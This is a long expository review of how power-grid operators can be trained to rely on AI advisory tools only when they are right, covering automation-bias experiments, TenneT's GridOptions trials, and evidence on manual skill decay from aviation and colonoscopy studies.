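Automatic scenario writing is older than language models. Wallison and colleagues mention an earlier method that used artificial intelligence to match scenarios to the trainee's experience and the goals of the training, but it needed heavy computation and large amounts of real operating data. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that most existing scenarios are rigid scripts that everyone must follow regardless of experience. They proposed a simulator that would assess a trainee's level during the exercise, adjust the difficulty, and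 detect mistakes such as changing generation in a way that makes an overload worse.

In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (July 2026), Picault and Goubet proposed connecting AI agents to several grid simulation programs. Trainees could explore how the grid behaves without learning each program's interface, and the agents would suggest alternative approaches when experienced colleagues had no time to teach. The proposal is closer to a tutor for grid studies than to a generator of emergency drills, but agents that can run the programs could plausibly draft drills too.

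An instructor would still have to check scenarios written by an AI system. Bose and colleagues warn that it is difficult to get credible results when an exercise takes the grid through conditions nobody has studied, and an AI system that invents unusual emergencies will produce such conditions. If that system was trained on the same records as the advisory tool, it may also leave out the kinds of days on which the tool fails. A library of past tool errors, written by people who investigated them, would be a good supplement.

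### Evidence that the training works

The studies closest to the problem are small or poorly reported. In PNNL's 2006 trial, experienced operators from the Bonneville Power Administration faced broken instruments and fake signals from hackers in a simulator. They then took a cybersecurity class and worked another simulated shift. Jeff Dagle, an engineer on the project, reported that operators who had become aware of the danger found new courses of action and solved problems faster. Their responses also varied significantly.

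PNNL's announcement of the trial doesn't state how many operators took part or how long they took to solve the problems, and it mentions no comparison group. By the second session, the operators knew that the readings might be false, which they wouldn't know on a normal shift. Some of the improvement could have come from that warning or from having used the simulator once before. The trial is reasonable evidence that operators can learn to question their screens, but it can't show how much they improved or whether they questioned their screens at work.

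A Russian grid company reported much larger effects. According to *Training program for operational and dispatching personnel of a grid company* (2026), errors in preparing switching forms fell by 75% over a year of training, and errors in the initial analysis of emergencies fell by 90%. The training covered protection and automation equipment, but the published summary doesn't mention a simulator. It also doesn't mention a comparison group, so new forms, closer supervision or an unusually bad starting year could explain part of the fall. Still, error counts from real work are a better measure of training than trainees' opinions of the course.

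Wenskovitch and colleagues had a single participant work through seven scenarios with and without ACAT, and estimated mental workload from changes in heartbeat. Of the six scenarios they could analyse, workload was clearly higher with the tool in three, higher with the tool on some measures in one, higher without the tool in one, and mixed in one. The tool was at an early stage of development, and the study wasn't designed to measure training. Still, the results suggest that adding a tool can make an exercise harder, so an operator who passes without it may not pass when using it.

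The participant solved the seventh scenario from memory, too quickly for the researchers to get usable heartbeat data, even though they had made sure nobody saw a scenario twice on the same day. A company that tests operators on the same emergency before and after a course may likewise be measuring how well they remember the emergency.

PNNL has run two experiments with control groups, but they compared decisions with and without a visualisation tool. Researchers could better test training by randomly assigning operators to an ordinary course or one that includes tool errors, then giving everyone an unfamiliar scenario. If 60% of the ordinary group and 80% of the other group would catch the error, the experiment would need about 80 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is too many for most companies but not for a regional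 drill with 250 participants, although operators working in teams would provide less information than the same number working alone.

Even that experiment would compare one simulator session with another. Aviation researchers can go further because student pilots perform the same manoeuvres in a real aircraft soon afterwards. They use a measure called the transfer effectiveness ratio:

(C − E) / S

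Here C is the flying time a student needs to reach the required standard without simulator training, E is the flying time needed after simulator training, and S is the time spent in the simulator. If students normally need 10 hours in the air but need 7 after 5 hours in the simulator, the ratio is (10 − 7)/5 = 0.6, so each simulator hour saves 36 minutes of flying. Such experiments have generally found that simulator time replaces some flying time and that the first few hours save more than later ones.

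The general finding probably carries over to the grid, but the size of the effect doesn't, because much of what student pilots practise is handling the controls, while a grid operator mostly interprets readings and plans actions. Nuclear control rooms are a closer match, and US plants train their operators on simulators of their own control rooms. But serious nuclear accidents are too rare to compare trained and untrained crews on the job, so nuclear studies also rely largely on simulator performance. A grid's layout changes every day, so a memorised sequence is less useful there than in a plant.

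A more useful guide is the long-standing idea from transfer research that practice carries over best when the practised task has the same cues and responses as the real one. Operators who restore voltage on a good grid model practise reading the quantities and giving the orders they would at work. If the simulator has no advisory tool, they get no practice at noticing that its forecast was 94% and the grid reached only 81%.

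## Training operators to rely on a tool only when it is right

Training should aim for calibrated reliance, which means following a tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In the voltage exercise, an operator who never accepted the tool's advice would have avoided starting the wrong plant, but would also lose the tool's help whenever it was right.

### Measuring reliance

A company can measure calibrated reliance with two rates: the share of correct recommendations that an operator accepts, a, and the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, r. If a share q of the tool's recommendations are correct, the operator makes the right choice in a share

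qa + (1 − q)r

of all cases. This overall figure says very little about r when the tool is good, because q is then close to 1. Suppose three operators each receive the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are correct:

| Operator | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 950 of 950 (100%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 95% |
| Checks fairly well | 912 of 950 (96%) | 38 of 50 (76%) | 95% |
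| Suspects everything | 760 of 950 (80%) | 48 of 50 (96%) | 81% |

The first two operators have the same overall score, but the one who accepts everything followed 50 wrong recommendations, while the one who checks followed 12 and rejected 38 correct ones. The checker is the better operator if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice, which is usually true when a rejection only means spending a few minutes working out the remedy by hand.

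The suspicious operator followed 2 wrong recommendations and rejected 190 correct ones. That is 10 fewer bad actions than the checker but 152 more needless rejections, so the extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a bad action does more than about 15 times as much harm as a needless rejection. A switching action that could start a cascade might do that much harm. But if the tool correctly advises an operator to disconnect customers within minutes, rejecting the advice could be the most harmful mistake.

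A log of how often an operator accepts advice is no better than the overall score. An operator who accepts 95% of the advice from a tool that is right 95% of the time looks well calibrated, but could be rejecting one recommendation in 20 at random, which would catch only two or three of the 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations. For a tool that gives warnings, the company also needs to count the problems the operator finds when the tool gives no warning.

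### From checking to pressing "proceed"

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence (what psychologists call a commission error) or to miss a problem the machine doesn't flag (an omission error).

The usual account of how the bias develops starts with a conscientious operator who, in the first week with a new tool, compares every recommendation with the line flows and the maintenance list. The tool is right each time, so the operator drops one check, then another when nothing bad happens, and after some months just glances at the screen and presses "proceed". *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop, because each shortcut saves effort and has no visible consequences as long as the tool works.

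The more accurate a tool is, the more tempted operators are to skip checking it. If a check takes three minutes and one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, an operator will spend 50 hours checking for every error found. Slides from the National Academies on trust in automation use the same error rate, 0.1%, as an example of a failure that the typical user never encounters. An operator who has never seen the tool fail has no experience that would justify the checking, and failure training is meant to provide that experience.

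### Exposing trainees to failures

The main experiments on this training come from one group at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life support system, which controlled oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions, while doing two smaller tasks. When something broke, such as a valve or a sensor, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and proposed a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. The set-up is far simpler than a control room, but it is reasonably similar to an operator's work with an advisory tool.

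*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports the group's first experiment, in which some trainees received wrong diagnoses during practice and others were only told that the aid might fail. The trainees who had received wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they didn't check the system any more than the others did while the aid was silent, so the practice hadn't taught them to watch for faults the aid might miss.

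Bahner and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom they had to exclude. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training. The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

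Reichenbach and colleagues studied 88 engineering students, who first spent about four hours learning to find and fix faults without the diagnostic aid and had to pass a test before continuing. The students were also warned to check every diagnosis. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and it gave all of them a wrong one after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses.

| What the aid did in the test | Failures met earlier | Errors by people only warned | Errors by people warned and exposed |
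|---|---|---|---|
| Raised no alarm, first time | Missed alarms | 80% | 18% |
| Raised no alarm, second time | Missed alarms | 22% | 18% |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis | Missed alarms | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis | A wrong diagnosis | 20% | 5% |

The first three rows come from Bahner and colleagues and the last from Reichenbach and colleagues. In both experiments, exposure helped people with the kind of failure they had already met. In the second row, one real failure taught the warned-only group about as much as the training had taught the others. On a grid, that first failure might cause a blackout, so it is much better for operators to meet it on a simulator.

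The third row is the most awkward result for course designers, because practice with missed alarms did not measurably help people deal with wrong advice. With only 23 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but the first experiment also found that practice with wrong advice did not measurably help with missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every function the aid performs. For a grid tool that both warns and recommends, that means at least one exercise in which it misses a problem and one in which it proposes the wrong remedy. The experiments compared failures of different functions, so they don't show whether practice with a frozen weather feed would help an operator notice a wrong line status that affects the same recommendation.

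### How far the results reach

The difference between 20% and 5% is large but based on few errors, 9 among the 44 people who had only been warned and 2 among the 44 who had experienced a failure. With one more error in the exposed group, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. Both experiments used the same simulated spacecraft, and the later one tested people at most a few hours after they had experienced the failure, but System Operators may go months between a training session and a bad recommendation.

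Reichenbach and colleagues did find one encouraging sign that the effect lasts. The early failure sharply reduced people's stated trust in the aid, and that trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level. Their checking didn't decline as their trust recovered. They still looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for people who had experienced no failure.

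The same experiment gives little support to the idea that people gradually check less. Among people who had only been warned, six followed the wrong diagnosis when it came after 5 correct ones, and three did when it came after 20. Their checking also didn't decline significantly over the two hours. A decline may take weeks, which a laboratory session can't show, or some people may check poorly from the first day. A company could tell which by testing operators soon after a tool arrives and again six months later. The result would matter for training, because a good introductory course might be enough for operators who check poorly at the start but not for those whose checking declines later.

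Eleven people followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Six of them had skipped at least one reading they needed. The other five had opened every one, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this looking but not seeing. A record of which screens an operator opened therefore can't prove that the operator checked the advice. An instructor learns more by stopping the exercise and asking what the readings were, or by having the operator predict a reading before opening the display.

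*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a well-known review, is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. That is compatible with the Berlin results if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two people who had encountered a failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. A fall from 20% to 5% would still be well worthwhile in a control room. The review's conclusion about expertise is more troubling, because it means trainers cannot assume that experienced System Operators would do better than students.

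### Being told, seeing it happen and getting feedback

Every participant in the two later experiments received a warning, so the results measure what experience adds to a warning, not whether a warning alone is better than none. A warning alone was often not enough. Among participants who had only been told to cross-check, a fifth in one experiment and about three-quarters in the other accepted a wrong diagnosis.

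Experience may work better because it gives people something specific to look for, or because people remember being caught out. Feedback could also explain part of the effect. In the missed-alarm experiment, trainees wrote down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after every 20-minute unit, so those who overlooked a silent failure found out. A company that put the same failures into a drill without telling operators which ones they had missed might get a much weaker result.

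Training could also include feedback on each operator's own reliance on the tool. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) proposes "mirroring", in which the AI shows people patterns in their own behaviour so that they become aware of their biases. An operator might learn, for instance, that they accepted 58 of 60 correct recommendations in this year's drills but also 7 of 10 wrong ones. The idea is plausible, and it addresses a weakness that warnings can't, since people who look at information without taking it in presumably believe they have checked it. But the paper reports no experiment showing that mirroring changes what people do.

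Mirroring would also be hard to do during ordinary shifts. Operators may never find out whether the tool's advice was right, especially if they rejected it and did something else. A good tool also gives wrong advice too rarely for an individual operator's score to be meaningful. If the tool makes 10 errors a year, an operator's improvement from rejecting 3 of them to rejecting 5 could easily be luck. Simulator sessions avoid both problems because the instructor knows whether the advice is right and chooses how many errors to include.

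### Studies with grid operators

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, argued that operators had to deal with more information, uncertainty and separate applications than the usual supervision software could reasonably handle. RTE and TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and a large part of Germany's, are now partners in AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million.

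TenneT has gone furthest in testing such a tool with real operators. Its GridOptions tool predicts overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and suggests changes to substation connections to relieve them. It shows a range of options with the evidence for and against each, and the operator makes every decision. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a control-room test with all eight of the senior operators who use the tool.

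The eight operators worked through 11 small tasks. Four made no mistakes and needed no help, two had a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but everyone finished. Their scores on a trust questionnaire averaged 69 out of 100. Three of the operators then used the tool freely while the researchers recorded them. They rated its usability 92 out of 100 and reported a workload of zero. The researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the earlier tasks, so the workload figure probably makes the tool look easier to use than it is.

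These results show that the operators could use GridOptions and liked it. They can't show whether the operators relied on it only when it was right, because none of the situations included a poor suggestion. The study therefore offers some evidence about the rate a and none about the rate r. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing next whether operators notice and handle less ideal advice.

Such a test should look at whether operators skip the final steps. In the recordings, the operators followed almost exactly the same sequence, but they sometimes skipped the last two steps, which were to open the substation drawing and read the exact switching actions. This was efficient because they already knew the actions. But if the tool had proposed a familiar plan with one breaker changed, they could have noticed the change by checking the drawing.

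TenneT's later work examines how the display should change with the time available. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports two control room sessions in which operators thought aloud, and finds that their decisions depended heavily on the time left and the uncertainty of the forecast. A day ahead, operators can compare several scenarios and test plans against each other. When a line has just failed, the proposed design has the operator narrow the search to one region, ask for results in under five minutes, and then choose a single plan.

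Koster and colleagues state that showing operators the evidence for and against each option reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is a sensible design principle, but they haven't tested it with wrong advice, and neither did the earlier study. It will also probably help least in the last few minutes before a deadline, when operators have the least time to read the evidence and the most reason to accept the option at the top of the list.

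According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, AI4REALNET's wider test plan includes 62 performance measures, 12 scenarios, simulated cyberattacks and failures, and protocols for assessing operators' trust, workload and experience. Trust ratings alone would be a poor substitute for the two rates. In the Berlin experiment, people's trust recovered while their checking stayed the same, so a questionnaire would have wrongly suggested that the effect of the failure was wearing off.

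### Which knowledge to train

NERC's white paper on AI is only advice, so each company has to decide which skills its operators need. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include researchers from RTE and TenneT, offer a useful starting point. They list four things a person needs to understand to make good decisions with AI: the system, the AI, oneself, and how colleagues' decisions affect each other. The evidence for training is stronger for some of these than for others.

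Operators need to know the system well enough to work out a remedy themselves, or they can't judge the one a tool suggests. But this knowledge isn't enough on its own, since 11 of the 88 students followed a wrong diagnosis even though all of them had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. A company that teaches power flows thoroughly but doesn't cover the tool would run much the same risk.

The Berlin experiments support training people in the AI's capabilities and limits, provided that they experience the limits. The training has to cover each of the tool's functions, and a lecture on how neural networks work would be a poor substitute for an exercise. But operators do need some explanation of why the tool fails, because someone who has seen it fail once without knowing why may look for exactly the same failure next time and miss a different one.

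The best evidence on self-knowledge is indirect. Four people checked everything but couldn't report what they had seen, which suggests that operators are poor judges of their own checking. Feedback might correct that, but none of these studies measured whether it does. A company could try feedback cheaply by scoring operators on both rates in drills it already runs.

Colleagues can provide a second check, but a company shouldn't count on it. Two operators who each catch 76% of wrong recommendations will together miss only about 6% if their checks are independent. The checks might not be independent, because an operator who hears "the tool says start the river plant, and I agree" has two reasons to accept the advice. The review of automation bias found that the bias affects teams as well as individuals. Trainers could have the second operator assess the grid before hearing the recommendation,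 although an emergency may not leave time for this.

### When training can't overcome workload or design

The objection to this training is that operators accept bad advice mainly because they are busy or the display is poor, and a course changes neither. The evidence that workload matters is fairly strong. According to the review, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

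A tool sometimes makes more recommendations than an operator has time to check. If it makes 30 in an hour during a storm and each takes three minutes to check, checking them all would take 90 minutes. Failure training would make the operator feel worse about skipping checks but would not provide the time to do them. The company has to reduce the number of recommendations, bring in another person, or decide beforehand which ones need a full check.

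The objection is weaker at more moderate workloads. Exposure to failures reduced errors among the participants in Berlin even though they had to log carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to a signal that appeared at random. Those who had met a failure also took about as long to accept or reject a diagnosis as those who hadn't. It is unknown how much of this would hold during a flood of alarms.

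Better tool design may help more than training. AI4REALNET's developers are working on one promising feature, software meant to predict when an AI agent is about to fail so that it can alert the operator beforehand (Bessa 2026, in *AINETUS*). The partners planned to combine the project's components on a machine at RTE in April 2026.

Operators may come to rely on such an alert too. Suppose it catches 80% of the agent's errors, and an operator who checks everything catches 76% of them unaided. If the two work independently and the operator keeps checking, together they will catch about 95%. If the operator assumes the advice is sound whenever there is no alert, the operator and the alert will catch at most 80%, hardly better than the operator alone. The missed-alarm experiment suggests that many people will make this assumption unless they have seen the alert fail.

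### Teaching too much distrust

Failure training could also teach operators to ignore a good tool, because the tool fails so often in training. Bahner and colleagues had the aid miss two of ten faults. An instructor with a one-hour session will probably use a similar proportion, because a tool that failed once in 100 cases might not fail at all in that hour.

Suppose operators learn to treat a jump in the forecast as a warning sign, and the jump appears with 80% of the tool's wrong recommendations and 10% of its correct ones. In a simulator where 20% of all recommendations are wrong, two out of three recommendations that come with a jump are wrong. In a control room where 1% of all recommendations are wrong, only about one in 13 of those with a jump is wrong. Operators who learned in the simulator to reject every recommendation with a jump would usually be rejecting good advice in the control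 room.

The remedy is to teach operators that the sign is a reason to check. Checking is right both in the drill and on shift, and it takes a few minutes. Instructors should also tell operators how often the live tool is wrong and explain that the drill contains far more errors than a normal shift. Operators can't learn the live error rate from practice, because no drill of reasonable length could demonstrate a rate of 1%.

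The Berlin results are only mildly reassuring about this danger. Exposure made people check more without making them measurably slower, which is what a company would want. But neither report gives the share of correct diagnoses that people rejected, so *a* could have fallen without anyone noticing. Any company that runs failure drills should also record that rate. In the debriefing, it should treat a needless rejection as an error and ask the same questions about what the operator saw and expected.

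## Whether practice preserves manual skill as automation grows

An operator who rejects a tool's advice or loses the tool still has to run the grid. That takes manual skill, which here means the ability to assess and operate the grid without the tool. Evidence from other professions suggests that the mental parts of manual skill fade sooner than the physical ones.

### What operators do by hand

Balancing by hand means working out how much generation to add or remove when the automatic control has stopped. Suppose a Balancing Authority has agreed to export 300 megawatts but is exporting only 240, and slightly low frequency adds 10 megawatts to the shortfall. The operator has to calculate that 70 more megawatts are needed, choose the plants and call them, then repeat the calculation a few minutes later because demand has changed.

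Judging limits without contingency analysis is harder. Suppose line A carries 600 megawatts, and about 40% of that would move to line B if A tripped. Line B already carries 700 megawatts, so it would then carry 940. If B's limit is 900, losing A would overload it, but no alarm shows this beforehand. The operator has to know the network to estimate the 40%, which changes whenever another line goes out of service.

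When switching by hand, operators must work out a sequence of steps that protects the equipment and the crews working on it. To restore a grid after a blackout, they start a plant that needs no outside power, energise a line from it, add customers in blocks small enough to keep frequency stable, and then join the separate islands they have built.

An advisory tool might take over limit judgements on every shift, leaving operators less practice at making them. It would affect restoration practice much less, because hardly any operators do restoration on shift even without the tool.

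### The argument that automation removes practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and aircraft, is the classic account of the problem. Designers automate what they can and expect a person to take over when the automation fails. But skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may be inexperienced by the time it fails. The failure also tends to come when something else has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than ordinary control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

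Automation weakens both operators' knowledge of how the system works and their mental picture of its current state. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it only by using it and seeing what happens. The mental picture, which operators keep while in control, consists of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build it up. A grid operator who has accepted recommendations all afternoon may understand power flow well but still lack a picture of that afternoon's grid, which a training course can't supply.

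Bainbridge's paper is mostly about machines that act on their own, but she applied the argument to advice too. People who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through.

Bainbridge backed this reasoning with scattered studies but did not measure how much skill operators lose. She also made an exception for operators who deal with frequent alarms, because they get plenty of practice in their normal work. Grid control rooms have many alarms, so the argument applies mainly where a tool starts handling them.

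*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents a related argument as an economic model. An organisation pays for practice because skilled people catch errors. When its automated checker improves, extra human skill catches fewer additional errors on a normal day, so the organisation pays for less practice. In the paper's illustration, an organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75%. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, but they show how skill can decline even when managers foresee the loss and act rationally.

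### How fast skill fades without use

Researchers usually measure skill decay by testing people at the end of training, waiting, and testing them again. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines results from 457 reports. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. At those rates, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

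At a loss of 0.08 standard deviations per month, six months without practice would lower accuracy by 0.48 standard deviations. Someone of average accuracy at the end of training would then be less accurate than about two-thirds of the group had been when newly trained.

Those figures cover skills with a physical component, such as medical procedures, so they can't be applied directly to an operator estimating flows. In the doctoral thesis behind the analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) notes that nearly half of the gaps between tests lasted a week or less. The estimates for six months or a year rest on fewer studies. Tatel found that people retained real-world and complex tasks better than simple laboratory ones, which is mildly encouraging for grid operators.

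Research on pilots suggests the opposite. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, describe a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to proficiency and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and handle the controls held up surprisingly well, but they got significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and calculating in their heads.

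Unlike someone who stops working for four months, an operator with an advisory tool still watches the grid all day and gives up only part of the job. Watching the grid might be enough to preserve the skill.

### Hand-flying and thinking in the cockpit

Airline pilots are in much the same position because they supervise automation for most of a flight. Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

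The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound, even though only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the flying aids off. They did much worse at the mental work. Without the computer that tracks the route, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Nearly all of them still knew how to use the older navigation radio, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

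The researchers also disabled the warnings for instrument failures and introduced faults. When the altimeter showed a false altitude, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter. Twelve followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A grid operator would be making a similar mistake if they said a forecast looked odd but still used it to set reserves.

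About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the route computer on, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 5% when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This may be because people keep the skill only if they keep following the machine's work. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlation could also mean that weaker navigators' minds wander more.

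The study is good evidence of what experienced pilots couldn't do with the automation off. It is weaker evidence that automation caused the problem, because it had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation.

### Unaided detection after AI arrives

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

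Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. This is close to what a control room trainer would fear, that the same experts will do the same task less well once the tool is off.

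But other things changed besides the tool. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination lasted. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as would happen if those starting rates had been high partly by luck.

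Two other results make simple skill loss a less likely explanation. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls difficult to reconcile with skill loss. And with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before it was introduced. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software made up for, or the patients and the workload had changed.

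A longer study in Japan found no decline in unaided detection. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put the software in half of one centre's examination rooms and analysed 4,712 matched patients over three years. Doctors who had been good at unaided detection beforehand stayed good or improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, called this reassuring but pointed out that the research team included developers of the software.

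Together, the two studies are evidence against a general rule that experts lose skill once they start using AI, though it may still happen in some workplaces. The tool's benefit also matters. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, AI software raised detection for doctors at every skill level. Few hospitals would give that up to protect unaided skill, and a grid company is unlikely to give up a good forecast for the same reason.

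### What is known about grid operators

As of 2026, there appears to be no published study that measures whether System Operators lose skill after they start using an advisory tool. Few operators have used one long enough for such a study. In 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues described AI decision support in transmission control rooms as still at an early stage, and counted TenneT's GridOptions among the first such tools in use.

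The pilots and doctors are therefore the best guide, though both differ from grid operators in important ways. A doctor spots growths by eye in a few seconds, while an operator reasons about a network over several minutes. Navigating by chart is closer to an operator's work because pilots also have to keep track of a changing situation and plan ahead, which they did badly.

### Whether simulator sessions are enough

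Simulators seem most adequate for emergencies that have always been rare. Operators have long learned restoration from drills, because most of them will never see a total blackout. Since they never got this practice on shift, an advisory tool can't reduce it, and drills should remain adequate if they were adequate before.

Simulation can also teach well. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Bainbridge thought that even a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and Casner and colleagues saw good evidence that computer-based simulators might maintain pilots' mental skills.

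The argument fails for work that operators used to do every week. For example, an operator might have relieved three overloads a week by hand, or about 150 a year, before a tool began recommending the remedies. Three simulator days a year with five overloads each would provide 15. Those 15 might be harder and come with better feedback, but they would have to replace ten times as many on the job.

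Recent practice does seem to matter for manual skill. Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. Airline pilots also train regularly in simulators, but that training evidently hadn't evened out the differences in their performance.

Crews also know that a simulator session will contain an emergency, so they arrive alert and looking for it. An operator at four in the morning may be less alert after accepting 200 correct recommendations in a row. People may also behave differently when they know someone is watching, so a good drill score is evidence of what operators can do when they are ready.

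Casner and colleagues found that pilots who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instruments in their regular training handled the three faults no better than the others. They suggested that such training might cover only a few familiar failures. They compared seven pilots with nine, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. But their finding fits Bainbridge's warning that because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of set responses.

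Regulators of other risky work require recent practice on the job as well as simulator training. According to Gan and Gan, a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and must take an operating test every year. An operator who works fewer shifts must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

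These rules guarantee time on the job but not time working without automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to include manual flying in ordinary flights. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so.

PER-005-2 sets no interval for practicing manual skills. Neither its requirement to verify that operators can perform each task nor its simulation requirement includes practice without the advisory tool. Other NERC standards cover restoration and may set their own schedules for restoration drills.

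Frequent simulator sessions are probably enough to maintain operators' restoration skills, but a few sessions a year probably won't maintain their skill at judgements they no longer make in daily work because a tool has taken them over.

### Comparing the remedies

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. In a control room, one operator could work without the tool for an hour each shift while a colleague watched its output and stepped in if necessary. An operator on 12-hour shifts would get about 170 hours of practice a year this way. Of these remedies, only this one would make an operator keep a mental picture of the live grid for a sustained period.

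Most of those hours would be uneventful, however. If overloads arrive evenly, one tool-free hour in 12 would include only about 12 of the year's 150, and fewer if supervisors choose quiet hours for safety. Tool-free time also doesn't guarantee that operators keep their skill. The Polish centres switched the software off on some days, and doctors did 47% of the later examinations without it, but their unaided detection still fell. Unaided detection did not fall at the Japanese centre, which had a similar split.

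The evidence better supports short drills spread over the year. Tatel found that people who had occasional chances to perform a task kept their accuracy better, though not their speed. A company with 24 training hours a year for each operator could schedule them as one three-day block or as two hours a month. If accuracy declines by 0.08 standard deviations a month, it would fall by 0.96 standard deviations between yearly blocks but by 0.08 between monthly drills. This assumes that each drill fully restores the skill, which is optimistic for a two-hour session.

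Tatel also points out that people do badly on their first attempt after a long break and then recover quickly. It is therefore better to record an operator's first score than to average five attempts, because a real emergency allows only one attempt and the average would overestimate how well the operator would cope.

Having operators decide before they see the advice would build practice into ordinary work. The screen would show the overload but hide the recommendation until the operator entered a remedy, then show the two side by side. If the software did this for one overload in five, an operator would work through 30 a year, which would take two and a half hours at five minutes each.

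| Arrangement | Overloads worked out by hand each year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 150 | Gives up the tool's help |
| One hour in 12 without the tool | About 12 | Few hard cases |
| Three simulator days | 15 | Operators expect trouble |
| Deciding first, one time in five | 30 | Unsuitable when time is short |

Deciding before seeing the tool's advice also gives operators the feedback that Bainbridge thought essential to learning, although that feedback will mislead them when the tool is wrong. It gives them a task, which is more realistic than telling them to pay closer attention. Casner and colleagues considered training pilots to monitor automation more actively, but doubted whether people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

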